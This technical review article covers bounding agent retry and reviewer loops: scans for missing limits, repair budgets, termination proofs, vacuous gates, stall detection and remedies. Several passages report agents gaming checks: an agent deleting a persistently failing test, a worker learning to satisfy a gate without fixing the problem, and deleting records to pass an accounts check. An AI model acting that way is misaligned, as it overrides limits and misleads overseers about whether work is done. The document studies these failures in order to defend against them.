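In LiteRAG, another project that Hou and colleagues examined, a planner requests plans from a model until it gets an acceptable one. If the reply is unreadable, the code ignores the error and repeats the request. If the program rejects the plan, it resets the success flag and repeats the request. This returning gate has no limit on rejections. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar cycle for empty replies. The code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and retries while the replies stay empty.

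A time limit can also fail to stop a long attempt if the code checks it only between attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this in one of their own loops, which had a declared limit of 120 seconds but ran a single attempt for more than 300. An unrelated default in the program that launched the agent finally stopped the attempt.

The time limit was also too short in most of the loops. Of Bhardwaj and colleagues' 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each, while real agents took a median of 48 seconds per turn. Nobody had noticed because the limit was not enforced and the demonstration worker used in testing needed only 0.4 seconds. With the limit enforced, a typical real agent would have run out of time during its second attempt. For every declared limit, the team now asks which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

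### Searching 6,549 projects for missing limits

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop") to find out how common such gaps are. The program analyzes an agent project's source code without running it. An ordinary search for loops in the code would miss many cycles because frameworks often create them indirectly. In LangGraph, for example, a developer declares which stages may follow which, and the framework repeats them.

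IAL-Scan therefore first translates the code into a common vocabulary that covers eight frameworks. It records model calls, tool calls, stored state that grows, conditions for continuing, exits, and limits. It then builds a graph with these elements as nodes and possible transfers of control as edges. A group of nodes that can all reach one another forms a cycle.

IAL-Scan keeps a cycle if an agent can enter it and if repeating it makes costly calls or enlarges the stored state. It then identifies what determines whether the cycle continues, such as a model's reply, a tool's result or a fixed counter. A limit counts only if it constrains that condition or the whole stretch of execution containing the cycle. In the bisheng example, IAL-Scan records the exit but doesn't treat it as a limit, because the exit depends on the model's output.

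Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. It flagged 340 candidate failures in 264 projects, and a language model filtered these down to 74. Two of the researchers checked the 74 by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

| Cycle without an effective limit | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejection | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
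| Conversations among agents | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Runner, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 4 |

Reviewer loops could fall under several of these headings, so the study doesn't show how many of the 68 involve a review gate. In 26 of the 68, a model's output controlled when the cycle ended. The researchers confirmed the failures by reading code, which shows that a guarantee is missing, but many of these programs may never have run out of control.

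The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned. Of the tool's 74 findings, 68 were right, a precision of 91.9%. In the other six, a limit existed but the tool didn't recognise it. The true share is probably higher than 0.7%, because the tool may also have missed some failures, which precision doesn't measure.

Hou and colleagues looked for missed cases by giving the same job to a coding agent and to a model prompted with one file at a time. These found 239 more locations, seven of which were real failures. But the comparison covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so only IAL-Scan searched the other 6,285.

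The filtering step may also have discarded real failures. In two repeat scans, the same model kept 64 and then 60 of the 68 failures the researchers had confirmed. Changing the model made a larger difference, and one alternative kept 41.

Wei (2026) surveyed 70 open-source agent projects in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* and reports that those built around a simple agent loop, 60% of the sample, commonly had no formal limit on attempts to recover from failure. Wei also saw endless recovery cycles in three of the four projects organised as graphs, but in none of the seven organised as state machines, where the code lists every permitted change of phase. Wei made no formal count and warns that other reviewers might classify the projects differently.

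The two studies also count different things. IAL-Scan accepts a framework's default limit as sufficient, so a project whose author never thought about limits can still pass.

The scan also can't detect a loop that has a limit but makes no progress, a case Hou and colleagues excluded from the start. The Tang pipeline would pass the scan because it has a step budget, even though most of its short tasks on Kimi used up the whole budget without one approval. Detecting this kind of stall requires evidence from the run.

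### One repair budget for the whole pipeline

A cap on one loop is easy to prove correct. The proof is harder when a later stage can send work back to an earlier one that has already finished, because the earlier stage then needs fresh attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a pipeline can still have a fixed maximum.

The basic unit here is a bounded loop, which has three parts: a worker that makes attempts, a gate that judges them, and a budget that caps the number of attempts. The gate must be independent, which here means that the worker can't change the gate's code or reference data, and the gate never reads the worker's account of what it did. An attempt is one run of the worker followed by one check. Each attempt raises a counter by one and nothing lowers it, so a loop with a cap of m ends after at most m attempts.

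In a pipeline of such loops, a stage that uses up its attempts can trigger a repair, which sends the work back to an earlier stage. That stage and every later one then run again with their attempts restored. The repair would achieve nothing without this reset, but because the reset raises the number of attempts remaining, the attempt limits alone no longer guarantee that the pipeline stops.

The number of repairs therefore needs a limit too, and separate limits for each stage may not stop the loop. Suppose a designer can return code that doesn't fit the design, and a coder can return a design that can't be built. Each starts with two returns, and receiving a return resets that stage's allowance to two. The designer returns the code and has one return left. The coder then returns the design, which resets the designer to two. Neither reaches zero, so the work can pass between them forever while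 both stay within their limits.

A single repair budget R for the whole run prevents this. Every repair anywhere lowers it by one, and nothing restores it.

The problem comes from restoring the counts, although Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute it to keeping them separately. If the designer and the coder each had two returns that could not be restored, there could be only four returns in total. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), a framework for analysing programs with language models, includes two solutions to this problem. Its analysis normally ends because each assessment can only move up a finite scale. To let assessments move down again, it either fixes the number of revisions allowed for each item or resets assessments in batches, called epochs, which need a separate limit, such as a maximum number for the whole analysis.

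### Why the count has to run out

A proof that the run ends needs a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. The number of attempts left doesn't work because a repair raises it, and the number of repairs left doesn't work because an ordinary attempt leaves it unchanged. Their sum doesn't work either, because a repair reduces the number of repairs left by one but may add several attempts.

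The proof treats the two numbers as a pair, with repairs left first, and orders pairs the way a dictionary orders words, so the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. An attempt lowers the pair because it lowers the second number and leaves the first unchanged. A repair lowers the pair because it lowers the first number, even if the second rises. For example, (1, 9) is smaller than (2, 4). Both numbers are whole and can't go below zero, and the second can never exceed the sum of the attempt caps, so the pair can fall only a finite number of times.

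In one run with three stages, a cap of 3 attempts per stage, and R = 2, the last stage never passes and every repair goes back to the first stage.

| Event | Repairs left | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 9 |
| Stages 1 and 2 each pass on the first attempt | 2 | 7 |
| Stage 3 fails three times | 2 | 4 |
| First repair | 1 | 9 |
| The same five attempts again | 1 | 4 |
| Second repair | 0 | 9 |
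| The same five attempts again | 0 | 4 |

The run stops there after 15 attempts, because stage 3 has none left and no repairs remain. In the worst case, stages 1 and 2 pass only on their third attempts, and each round uses all nine. With the original round and R repair rounds, the maximum is

(R + 1) × (the sum of the attempt caps).

Here that is 3 × 9 = 27 attempts. Each attempt includes a worker run and a gate check, so this small pipeline could use up to 54 stage executions. An operator can calculate that maximum from the configuration before the run, but the average number depends on approval probabilities, which are harder to know.

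The formula can overstate the maximum because it assumes that every repair restarts every stage. If both repairs went back only to stage 2, the pipeline could use at most 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 attempts. Raising the repair budget R from 2 to 9 would raise the formula's maximum from 27 attempts to 90.

The proof holds only if the software meets certain conditions. Each run of a worker or gate must end, which is why a time limit within each attempt matters. No stage can be waiting for a person. The repair count must also survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues read it from the run's permanent log, because a count held only in memory would reset to zero on every restart. When they removed this safeguard to see whether a test would catch the change, the test never finished.

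They also tested a loop capped at ten attempts, using a scripted worker that fixed one defective record per attempt. The number of attempts matched the prediction for all nine workloads, and the loop stopped at ten when there were 12 or 16 records to fix. This confirms that the controller counts attempts correctly, but the test doesn't measure how well real agents make repairs.

### Keeping finished stages closed

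Wei's design, Graph Harness, gets a smaller maximum by ruling out such repairs. Once a stage has finished, nothing can reopen it. If stage v has a time limit τ_v for each attempt and may retry b_v times, the longest possible run takes

Σ τ_v(b_v + 1),

plus any time spent waiting for people, which also has a limit. For three stages with two retries each and a limit of one minute per attempt, this is nine minutes. The pipeline with R = 2 could take 27 minutes if its attempts had the same limit. With R = 0, the two designs allow the same number of attempts.

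The saving has a drawback when a test reveals a fault in the code, because the coding stage has already finished and the test stage can't send the code back. The system first retries the failed stage, then changes that stage's settings, and finally asks for a new plan. Wei's theorem covers only one version of the plan, so a system that keeps replanning needs a separate limit on the number of versions.

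Graph Harness is a design proposal with no working implementation, and Wei presents it for tasks whose structure is known in advance. For those tasks, planning a fixed number of review and revision stages from the start would keep the smaller bound. For example, a plan could avoid cycles by having separate stages for a draft, a review, a revision and a final review.

### What stopping does not guarantee

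A pipeline can stay within every limit and still accomplish nothing. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' loops used its entire attempt budget on every run because the agent program exited without doing any work. The harness had not passed the program a setting it needed to load its configuration. The log recorded four failed attempts, although the worker had never started.

A run that ends in approval can also be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that their system reports a task as done only if the log contains a passing verdict for every stage, whatever the worker claims. The proof doesn't show that those verdicts are correct, and every extra attempt gives a gate another chance to pass defective work.

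Suppose a worker can't do a task, so that every submission is defective, and the gate passes each one with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that it passes at least one of m submissions is

1 − (1 − e)^m.

At e = 5%, the chance that the gate passes defective work is 14% after three attempts and 56% after 16, the most that the Tang pipeline's 32-step budget allows. With no cap on attempts, the gate would be certain to pass defective work eventually. A rule that forces approval at the limit would pass it sooner.

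Retries do less harm on tasks the worker can do, because sound work usually passes first. The danger comes from the mixture. Suppose the worker always solves 70% of tasks on the first attempt and never solves the other 30%, and the gate never rejects sound work. Raising the cap then adds nothing but defective approvals:

| Attempts allowed | Unsolvable tasks that pass | Share of accepted work that is defective |
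|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 14% | 6% |
| 16 | 56% | 19% |

Real tasks don't divide as neatly as those in the example, and some retries do produce sound work. But the example resembles Huang's records, where most issues that failed on the first attempt never passed.

Any statement about how reliable approved work is should therefore include the retry limit. According to Wei, the chance that every output in an approved run is correct is at least the product of the reliabilities of the stages' checks. With three checks that are each 95% reliable, that chance is at least 86%. Wei treats the reliabilities as known constants, but in the table above, the reliability of accepted work falls from 98% to 81% as the retry limit rises from 1 to 16, even though the gate stays the same.

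Nobody has tested whether e, the chance that the gate accepts faulty work, stays constant from one attempt to the next. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that it rises, because a worker that adapts to each rejection may learn to satisfy the gate without fixing the problem. If e went from 5% to 10% and then 15%, the chance of a false acceptance within three attempts would be 27% instead of 14%.

The errors could also be less independent than the formula assumes, which would lower the total. A test suite normally gives the same verdict on the same code, and Mahmud's model reviewers nearly always repeated their verdicts. Submitting a barely changed draft many times is therefore probably less risky than the formula implies.

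### Gates that pass missing work

Some gates accept empty output, so a worker can pass them without repeated attempts. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' loops asked an agent to repair a set of accounts. The gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty set of accounts meets both conditions, so an agent could have passed on its first attempt by deleting everything. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but no code enforced this.

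Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a gate vacuous. The fault arises because a statement about every item in a list is automatically true when the list is empty. It is hard to spot by reading the code line by line, because each check correctly states the requirement.

To look for more cases, they used a program to damage work that their gates had correctly passed, for example by emptying a file or replacing its contents with filler. The program had no access to the gates' code. They labeled each item defective or sound before running the gate, so the gate's verdict couldn't influence the count.

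They report 47 defective gates found in this way, all in code that had already passed review, and describe every one as satisfied by missing work. Their own breakdown is more mixed:

| Defect | Count |
|---|---|
| Accepted defective work | 20 |
| Still accepted it after a partial fix | 14 |
| Reported that the gate couldn't run instead of rejecting the work | 11 |
| Rejected sound work | 2 |

Only the 34 cases in the first two rows are false acceptances. The 11 wrong reports instead ended runs when the worker should have had another attempt. They also removed the hardest cases from the measurement, which made the remaining results look better than they were.

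After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 defective samples. But the same kinds of damage had guided the repairs, so this mainly showed that those tests could reveal no more flaws in the gates. Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the unchanged gates on new kinds of damage, which kept a file's structure but removed its substance. For example, a document kept its headings with nothing beneath them, and a program kept its functions but they no longer did anything.

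The gates accepted 14 of 60 such samples, or 23.3% (95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%). The first count was 21 of 67, but it included seven damaged samples that still met the requirement. For example, one gate required that tests contain no fixed waiting times, and an empty test contains none.

The 23.3% figure comes from testing one team's gates on deliberately hollowed-out work, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary agent mistakes get through. It also shouldn't replace e in the formula for repeated attempts, because these gates are ordinary programs, and one that accepts an empty document will accept it on the first attempt and every later one. Capping the number of attempts doesn't prevent this, and a worker under pressure to pass may well discover what a gate fails to check. In Lee's study, for example, an agent deleted a test that kept failing.

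The usual fix for a vacuous gate is to check that the work exists before checking anything else about it. The repaired accounts gate checks for the original transactions by their identifiers, so it also detects when an agent deletes only some of them. Every gate with the same fault needs the same repair. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already changed one gate to require text beneath each heading, but they had not changed three similar gates for legal documents, and all three were among the 14 failures.

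A pipeline can also require a model reviewer to approve whatever the deterministic gate passes. Because work must then satisfy both, even a poor reviewer can't increase the chance of falsely accepting any one submission. It can increase false rejections, and each of those uses up another attempt.

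## How can a system recognise a stalled loop, and what should it do next?

A hard limit ends a stalled loop only after the whole budget is used up, and the output has still not passed review. A system that detects the stall earlier can skip the remaining rounds or use them for something more likely to work. It also needs an accurate record of how the loop ended.

### Recording how a loop ended

*PairCoder* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one model writes code and another reviews it. The loop ends when the reviewer accepts the code or the rounds run out, and it returns a program either way. If the next stage receives only the program, it can't determine whether the reviewer accepted it.

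Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 end in approval and 40 run out of review rounds, and that 5% of the approved tasks and 70% of the unapproved ones are defective. If the log marks all 100 as "done", someone has to check every task to find the 31 defective ones. If the log records approved and unapproved tasks separately, someone who checks only the 40 unapproved tasks will see 28 of the 31.

Five end states cover most cases:

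| End state | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Every required gate passed this exact version | The work moves on |
| Rejected | A terminating gate refused the work | The task ends, with the reason on record |
| Out of budget | The loop reached its limit with blocking findings open | The best version goes to a person, or moves on marked as unapproved |
| No progress | A stall rule ended the loop before the limit | The system tries a response that fits the cause |
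| Checker error | The gate gave no valid verdict | The gate runs again, and the worker revises nothing |

A fault in the reviewer can look like an approval. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) tested faults in a reviewer that runs as a separate program. The reviewer could return a plausible clean verdict when only 1% of its input had arrived, and also when a single character was missing. Even if the program exits normally, the pipeline has to confirm that the reviewer received everything, for example by comparing checksums, before counting the verdict.

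*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) uses a similar list of end states: success, no-op (nothing to do), blocked, stalled and exhausted. Its stopping checklist covers whether a loop has named end states, whether it ever counts an error as a success, and whether it has rules for both budget and stagnation. PairCoder has a budget and a response to stagnation, but its published procedure has no separate label for running out of rounds.

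The checklist is advice. Macedo presents no experiment, only a hand count of 50 published loop designs, 37 of which name their end states.

The code that stops the loop should also record why it stopped. An earlier version of the software behind *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* worked out the reason afterwards with a second copy of the stopping rules. That copy checked the conditions in a different order, so the logged reason could be wrong.

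### Signs of a stall, and how they mislead

According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), the coding agent OpenHands already uses fixed rules to detect five patterns of being stuck. A reviewer loop provides more specific evidence of a stall, because every round produces findings, a draft and often test results.

The simplest sign of a stalled loop is that the number of blocking findings stops falling. This sign is misleading when one fault hides another. *RegoMender* (2026) repairs policies written in Rego, a language for access and security rules. In 698 of its 1,159 test cases, fixing the first kind of error exposed a different kind. In one case, the agents fixed a syntax error, then an outdated import, then a wrong type, and finally a failed security test. If each check reports one error, the count stays at one for four rounds even though the agents fix an error in each round. The count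 can also fall when nothing has been fixed, for example because a reviewer lost track of a defect.

The same finding in consecutive rounds is stronger evidence of a stall, although the worker may be dealing with other findings first. The system also has to decide when two findings are the same, and a reworded one can look new. RegoMender compares the kind and number of errors, and declares a stall after five iterations with no change in either. A loop that alternates between three and four errors would never meet that condition, because each change restarts the count of iterations.

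A finding can also persist because the report is out of date. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave models working programs with a failure report from an earlier, broken version. A 14-billion-parameter model broke 34 of 135 programs, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was current. In one task, a smaller model changed a cipher's correct shift of 4 back to the old, wrong shift of 12 in all five runs. Gao and colleagues recommend labelling every finding with a fingerprint of the version it describes, and refusing to revise if the fingerprint doesn't match the current draft.

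When a draft matches an earlier version, the loop is often repeating itself. The system can catch exact matches by storing a fingerprint of each draft, but a worker that rightly undoes a bad change also produces an exact match.

A draft that nearly repeats an earlier one is harder to judge than an exact repeat. The usual method compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but changing "<" to "<=" can fix a program while barely changing its embedding. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for revising telescope proposals, treats a revision as insubstantial if its similarity to the last draft is above 0.90. It stops early only if the revision is insubstantial and the reviewer's score has levelled off, because two different drafts can get the same score by chance.

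A loop can be making progress even when the number of passing tests stays the same, because some repairs need several changes before any more tests pass. The number also stays the same when a revision fixes one test and breaks another, so the system should compare which tests fail as well as how many.

A model can also look for stalls. In *DUPLEX*, Deng, Deng and colleagues (2026) had a model examine a coding agent's last 15 steps every five steps. The model lets the agent continue by default and doesn't count an ordinary failed command as a stall. They adopted this design after finding repeated local behaviour in 211 of 223 failed runs of another agent, but they didn't examine successful runs, where repetition may be just as common.

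### When each rule would fire

In this invented loop, one of the blocking findings is a way to bypass the login:

| Round | Blocking findings | Login bypass open | Tests passed (of 20) | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | no | 12 | new |
| 2 | 4 | yes | 16 | new |
| 3 | 2 | yes | 18 | new |
| 4 | 2 | yes | 18 | new |
| 5 | 3 | yes | 17 | new |
| 6 | 2 | yes | 18 | same as round 4 |
| 7 | 3 | yes | 17 | same as round 5 |

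A rule that stops when the same finding appears in three consecutive reviews would fire after round 4. A rule that stops after two rounds without a new lowest count would fire after round 5 (Macedo gives a similar example, "no-progress after two barren rounds"). A check for repeated drafts would fire in round 6, before the pipeline ran another review. A rule that requires three equal test results in a row would never fire, because the results alternate with the drafts.

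The lowest-count rule can also give a false alarm. Suppose the counts in another loop are 5, 3, 3, 3 and 0, and each fix exposes new faults. The rule would stop this loop after round 4, one revision before it succeeded. The same-finding rule would not, because the three findings are different each time. Requiring both rules to agree would let this loop finish and still stop the first loop after round 5, though that would take one extra round.

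### Does stopping early lower quality?

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* reports the closest experiment to a reviewer loop. A writer and a critic, both running on a small Llama model, worked on 60 questions that needed facts from several documents. A stopping rule ended the loop when two revisions in a row barely changed the answer's embedding. It used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. When the critic's approval was the only stopping rule, no run ended before the sixth round.

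This is weak evidence for the rule, because almost any early stop would have done well. A fixed cap of three rounds saved 53%, again with no detectable loss. Returning the first draft saved 86% and scored 0.700 out of 1, against 0.670 after six rounds. The answers were short and mostly didn't need revision. A more elaborate version of the rule, in which a model scored every draft to check for continued improvement, used 2.3 times as many tokens as running all six rounds.

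Longer writing may benefit from more rounds of revision. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), a writer agent revised stories for an editor agent, and scores rose only slowly after the third round. The experiment ended at five rounds, so later gains remain possible.

Two studies tested stopping rules in coding agents that had no review gate. One of them, *JevCoder* (2026), ended a repair when a separate judging component repeatedly gave low odds of progress. The agent solved 27 of 72 tasks with or without the rule, but used about 1.26 million fewer tokens per task with it. This is the best result so far for giving up on stalled work, although 72 tasks are too few to rule out a small drop in the solve rate.

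In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied runs that had apparently succeeded. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B issued another 18 commands on average after its own tests first passed. In 386 new runs, stopping the agent once the same patch had passed twice cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point. The experiment could not rule out a loss of more than two points, the margin the team had set in advance.

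They break down the loss from stopping as

r × u × δ,

where r is the share of runs the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch later, and δ is the net share of those changes that would have turned a wrong patch into a right one. If a rule stops 60% of runs and δ is 10%, the loss is 2.4 points when u is 40% and 0.6 points when u is 10%. Those two values of u match what Yang and colleagues found for the same model in two different agent programs, where the losses were 2.8 and 0.3 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised the share solved.

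The same calculation applies to a reviewer loop. A team can measure r and u from ordinary logs, but measuring δ requires knowing which drafts were correct.

### Matching the response to the cause

Stopping saves money but leaves the task unfinished. The alternatives address different causes, and only some of them have experimental support:

| Response | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
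| One arbiter chooses the remedy | Reviewers want incompatible fixes | Recommended only |
| Require evidence for a rejection | Speculative or mistaken findings | Tested, but not on stalled loops |
| Swap the two agents' roles | The worker repeats an approach that fails | Tests of when to swap |
| Restart from the best earlier version | Revisions have damaged the work | Tests with and without it |
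| Allow an override | The reviewer rejects sound work | In use, with no controlled test |
| Hand the case to a person | A missing fact or an unmade decision | Recommended only |

An arbiter would suit a case like Contrast Security's, where reviewers agreed on the fault but wanted different fixes. The arbiter could be a person, a model or a fixed order of priority among reviewers. It would group the findings about the same fault, choose one fix and send only that fix to the worker. It should also record the decision, or a reviewer could reopen the question in the next round.

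Requiring evidence removes weak findings, so the loop's exit rule has to let a draft pass when no findings remain. Under the strict rule in *Adversarial Review*, any discussion between the reviewer and the critic leads to another version, so the draft goes back to the worker even if the critic has persuaded the reviewer to withdraw the only finding.

#### Swapping roles

PairCoder borrows from pair programming. One model, the "driver", writes the code, and another, the "navigator", either accepts it or returns suggestions. If the navigator keeps asking for revisions, the two models swap roles.

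Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on the short HumanEval problems. Two copies of GPT-4 solved 91.0% of the problems, compared with 86.6% for a single copy. For GPT-3.5, the share rose from 69.5% to 81.2%. The pairs used roughly four times as many tokens as a single call. Current models are far stronger and solve nearly all problems of this kind, so the gains may not carry over to them.

Swapping roles worked best after two consecutive rejections. When the system waited for ten, accuracy was close to that of a single model, which suggests that the swap produced much of the gain. But the comparison varied only the timing of the swap and didn't test review without swapping. When the two models differ, a swap also gives the task to a new writer, and a fresh attempt by that model might have worked equally well. A weak partner can also lower accuracy. GPT-4 starting as driver with Baichuan2-13B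 as navigator solved 83.5%, less than GPT-4 alone.

#### Restarting from an earlier version

RegoMender provides the clearest evidence for restarting. When it detects a stall, it restores the version from before the stall, and a diagnosing agent reviews the failed attempts and suggests another approach. The full system repaired 77.9% of policies, compared with 66.4% when the rollback was removed. Since the rollback normally comes with a fresh diagnosis, it isn't clear how much restoring the older version helps by itself.

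The effect was smaller in DUPLEX, whose monitor restores both the code and the conversation to an earlier step. The full system solved 327 of 500 software issues. Without the monitor it solved 315, a difference small enough to be chance. In a reduced version with no communication between stages, the monitor made almost no difference (313 issues solved with it and 315 without).

Restarting works only if the system can recognise a good earlier version. In the writer-critic experiment, picking the best draft of each run in hindsight would have raised the average score to 0.785, but the system could not have identified that draft from any of the available signals. Tests make good versions of code easier to recognise. Gao and colleagues forced a small model to keep revising its programs, and the share that were correct fell from 82.0% after one revision to 67.3% after two. By the third revision,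 16% of runs had produced a correct program and then replaced it with an incorrect one.

They then tried a guard that accepted a revision only if it passed extra tests and otherwise kept the last version that passed. The unguarded loop broke 13 of the 135 programs that started out correct, while the guarded loop broke none. Of the 135 that started out broken, the guarded loop repaired 93 and the unguarded loop 100. The guarded loop ended with 228 correct programs, compared with 222, but approved only 211 of them, compared with 219. The 13 programs that the unguarded loop broke all came from three of the 27 tasks, so the guard's benefit is uncertain.

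After restoring an earlier version, the system should also discard or relabel the findings about later versions. Otherwise the worker will receive the kind of outdated report that led models to break working programs.

#### Giving the worker another answer

A worker that can only revise cannot respond properly when a reviewer's finding is wrong. Gao and colleagues propose three explicit actions: keep the code, patch it, or escalate with a reason. A "keep" action would have prevented the loss of a working program in five of their recorded runs, where a model replied that it was done without returning code and the software treated the reply as a failed patch.

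If the reviewer still rejects sound work, a person can override it, as Cloudflare's engineers sometimes do. The log should record the override and list the unresolved findings, so that the override isn't counted as the reviewer's approval.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends milder steps first. The system tells the agent to consider a fundamentally different strategy. If that fails, the system lists the approaches the agent has already tried and tells the agent to avoid them. The guide presents no test of either step.

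Some reviewer findings can't be resolved without information that neither agent has. In *FilingLoop*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 380 tasks from past US Securities and Exchange Commission reviews of company filings. One agent reviews a filing, and another answers for the company. The second agent can revise the filing, explain why no change is needed, ask for company facts or decline the reviewer's request.

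After each exchange, the reviewer marks every open concern as resolved, unresolved or awaiting company information, with a reason. Unresolved concerns go into the next exchange. Those awaiting information stay on record but don't keep the loop running. If a concern contains several requests, the reviewer may mark it as awaiting information only when every remaining request depends on missing facts, so that one unavailable figure doesn't delay a correction the agent could make now. The loop ends when no concerns are marked unresolved, or after three exchanges.

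At least 99% of tasks ran to completion in every system that Zhang and colleagues tested, but no system met every requirement in more than 5.3% of tasks. For the best version of FilingLoop, 88% of the unmet requirements belonged to concerns that the reviewer never raised. The three statuses can't help with those requirements, and no experiment compares the same system with and without the statuses.

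If the agents lack the information to resolve a concern, they eventually need a person who has it. That person should receive the best version so far, the open findings, the fixes already tried and their results, and the question the agents couldn't settle. A person given only the latest draft might have to repeat much of the loop's work to find out why it stopped.
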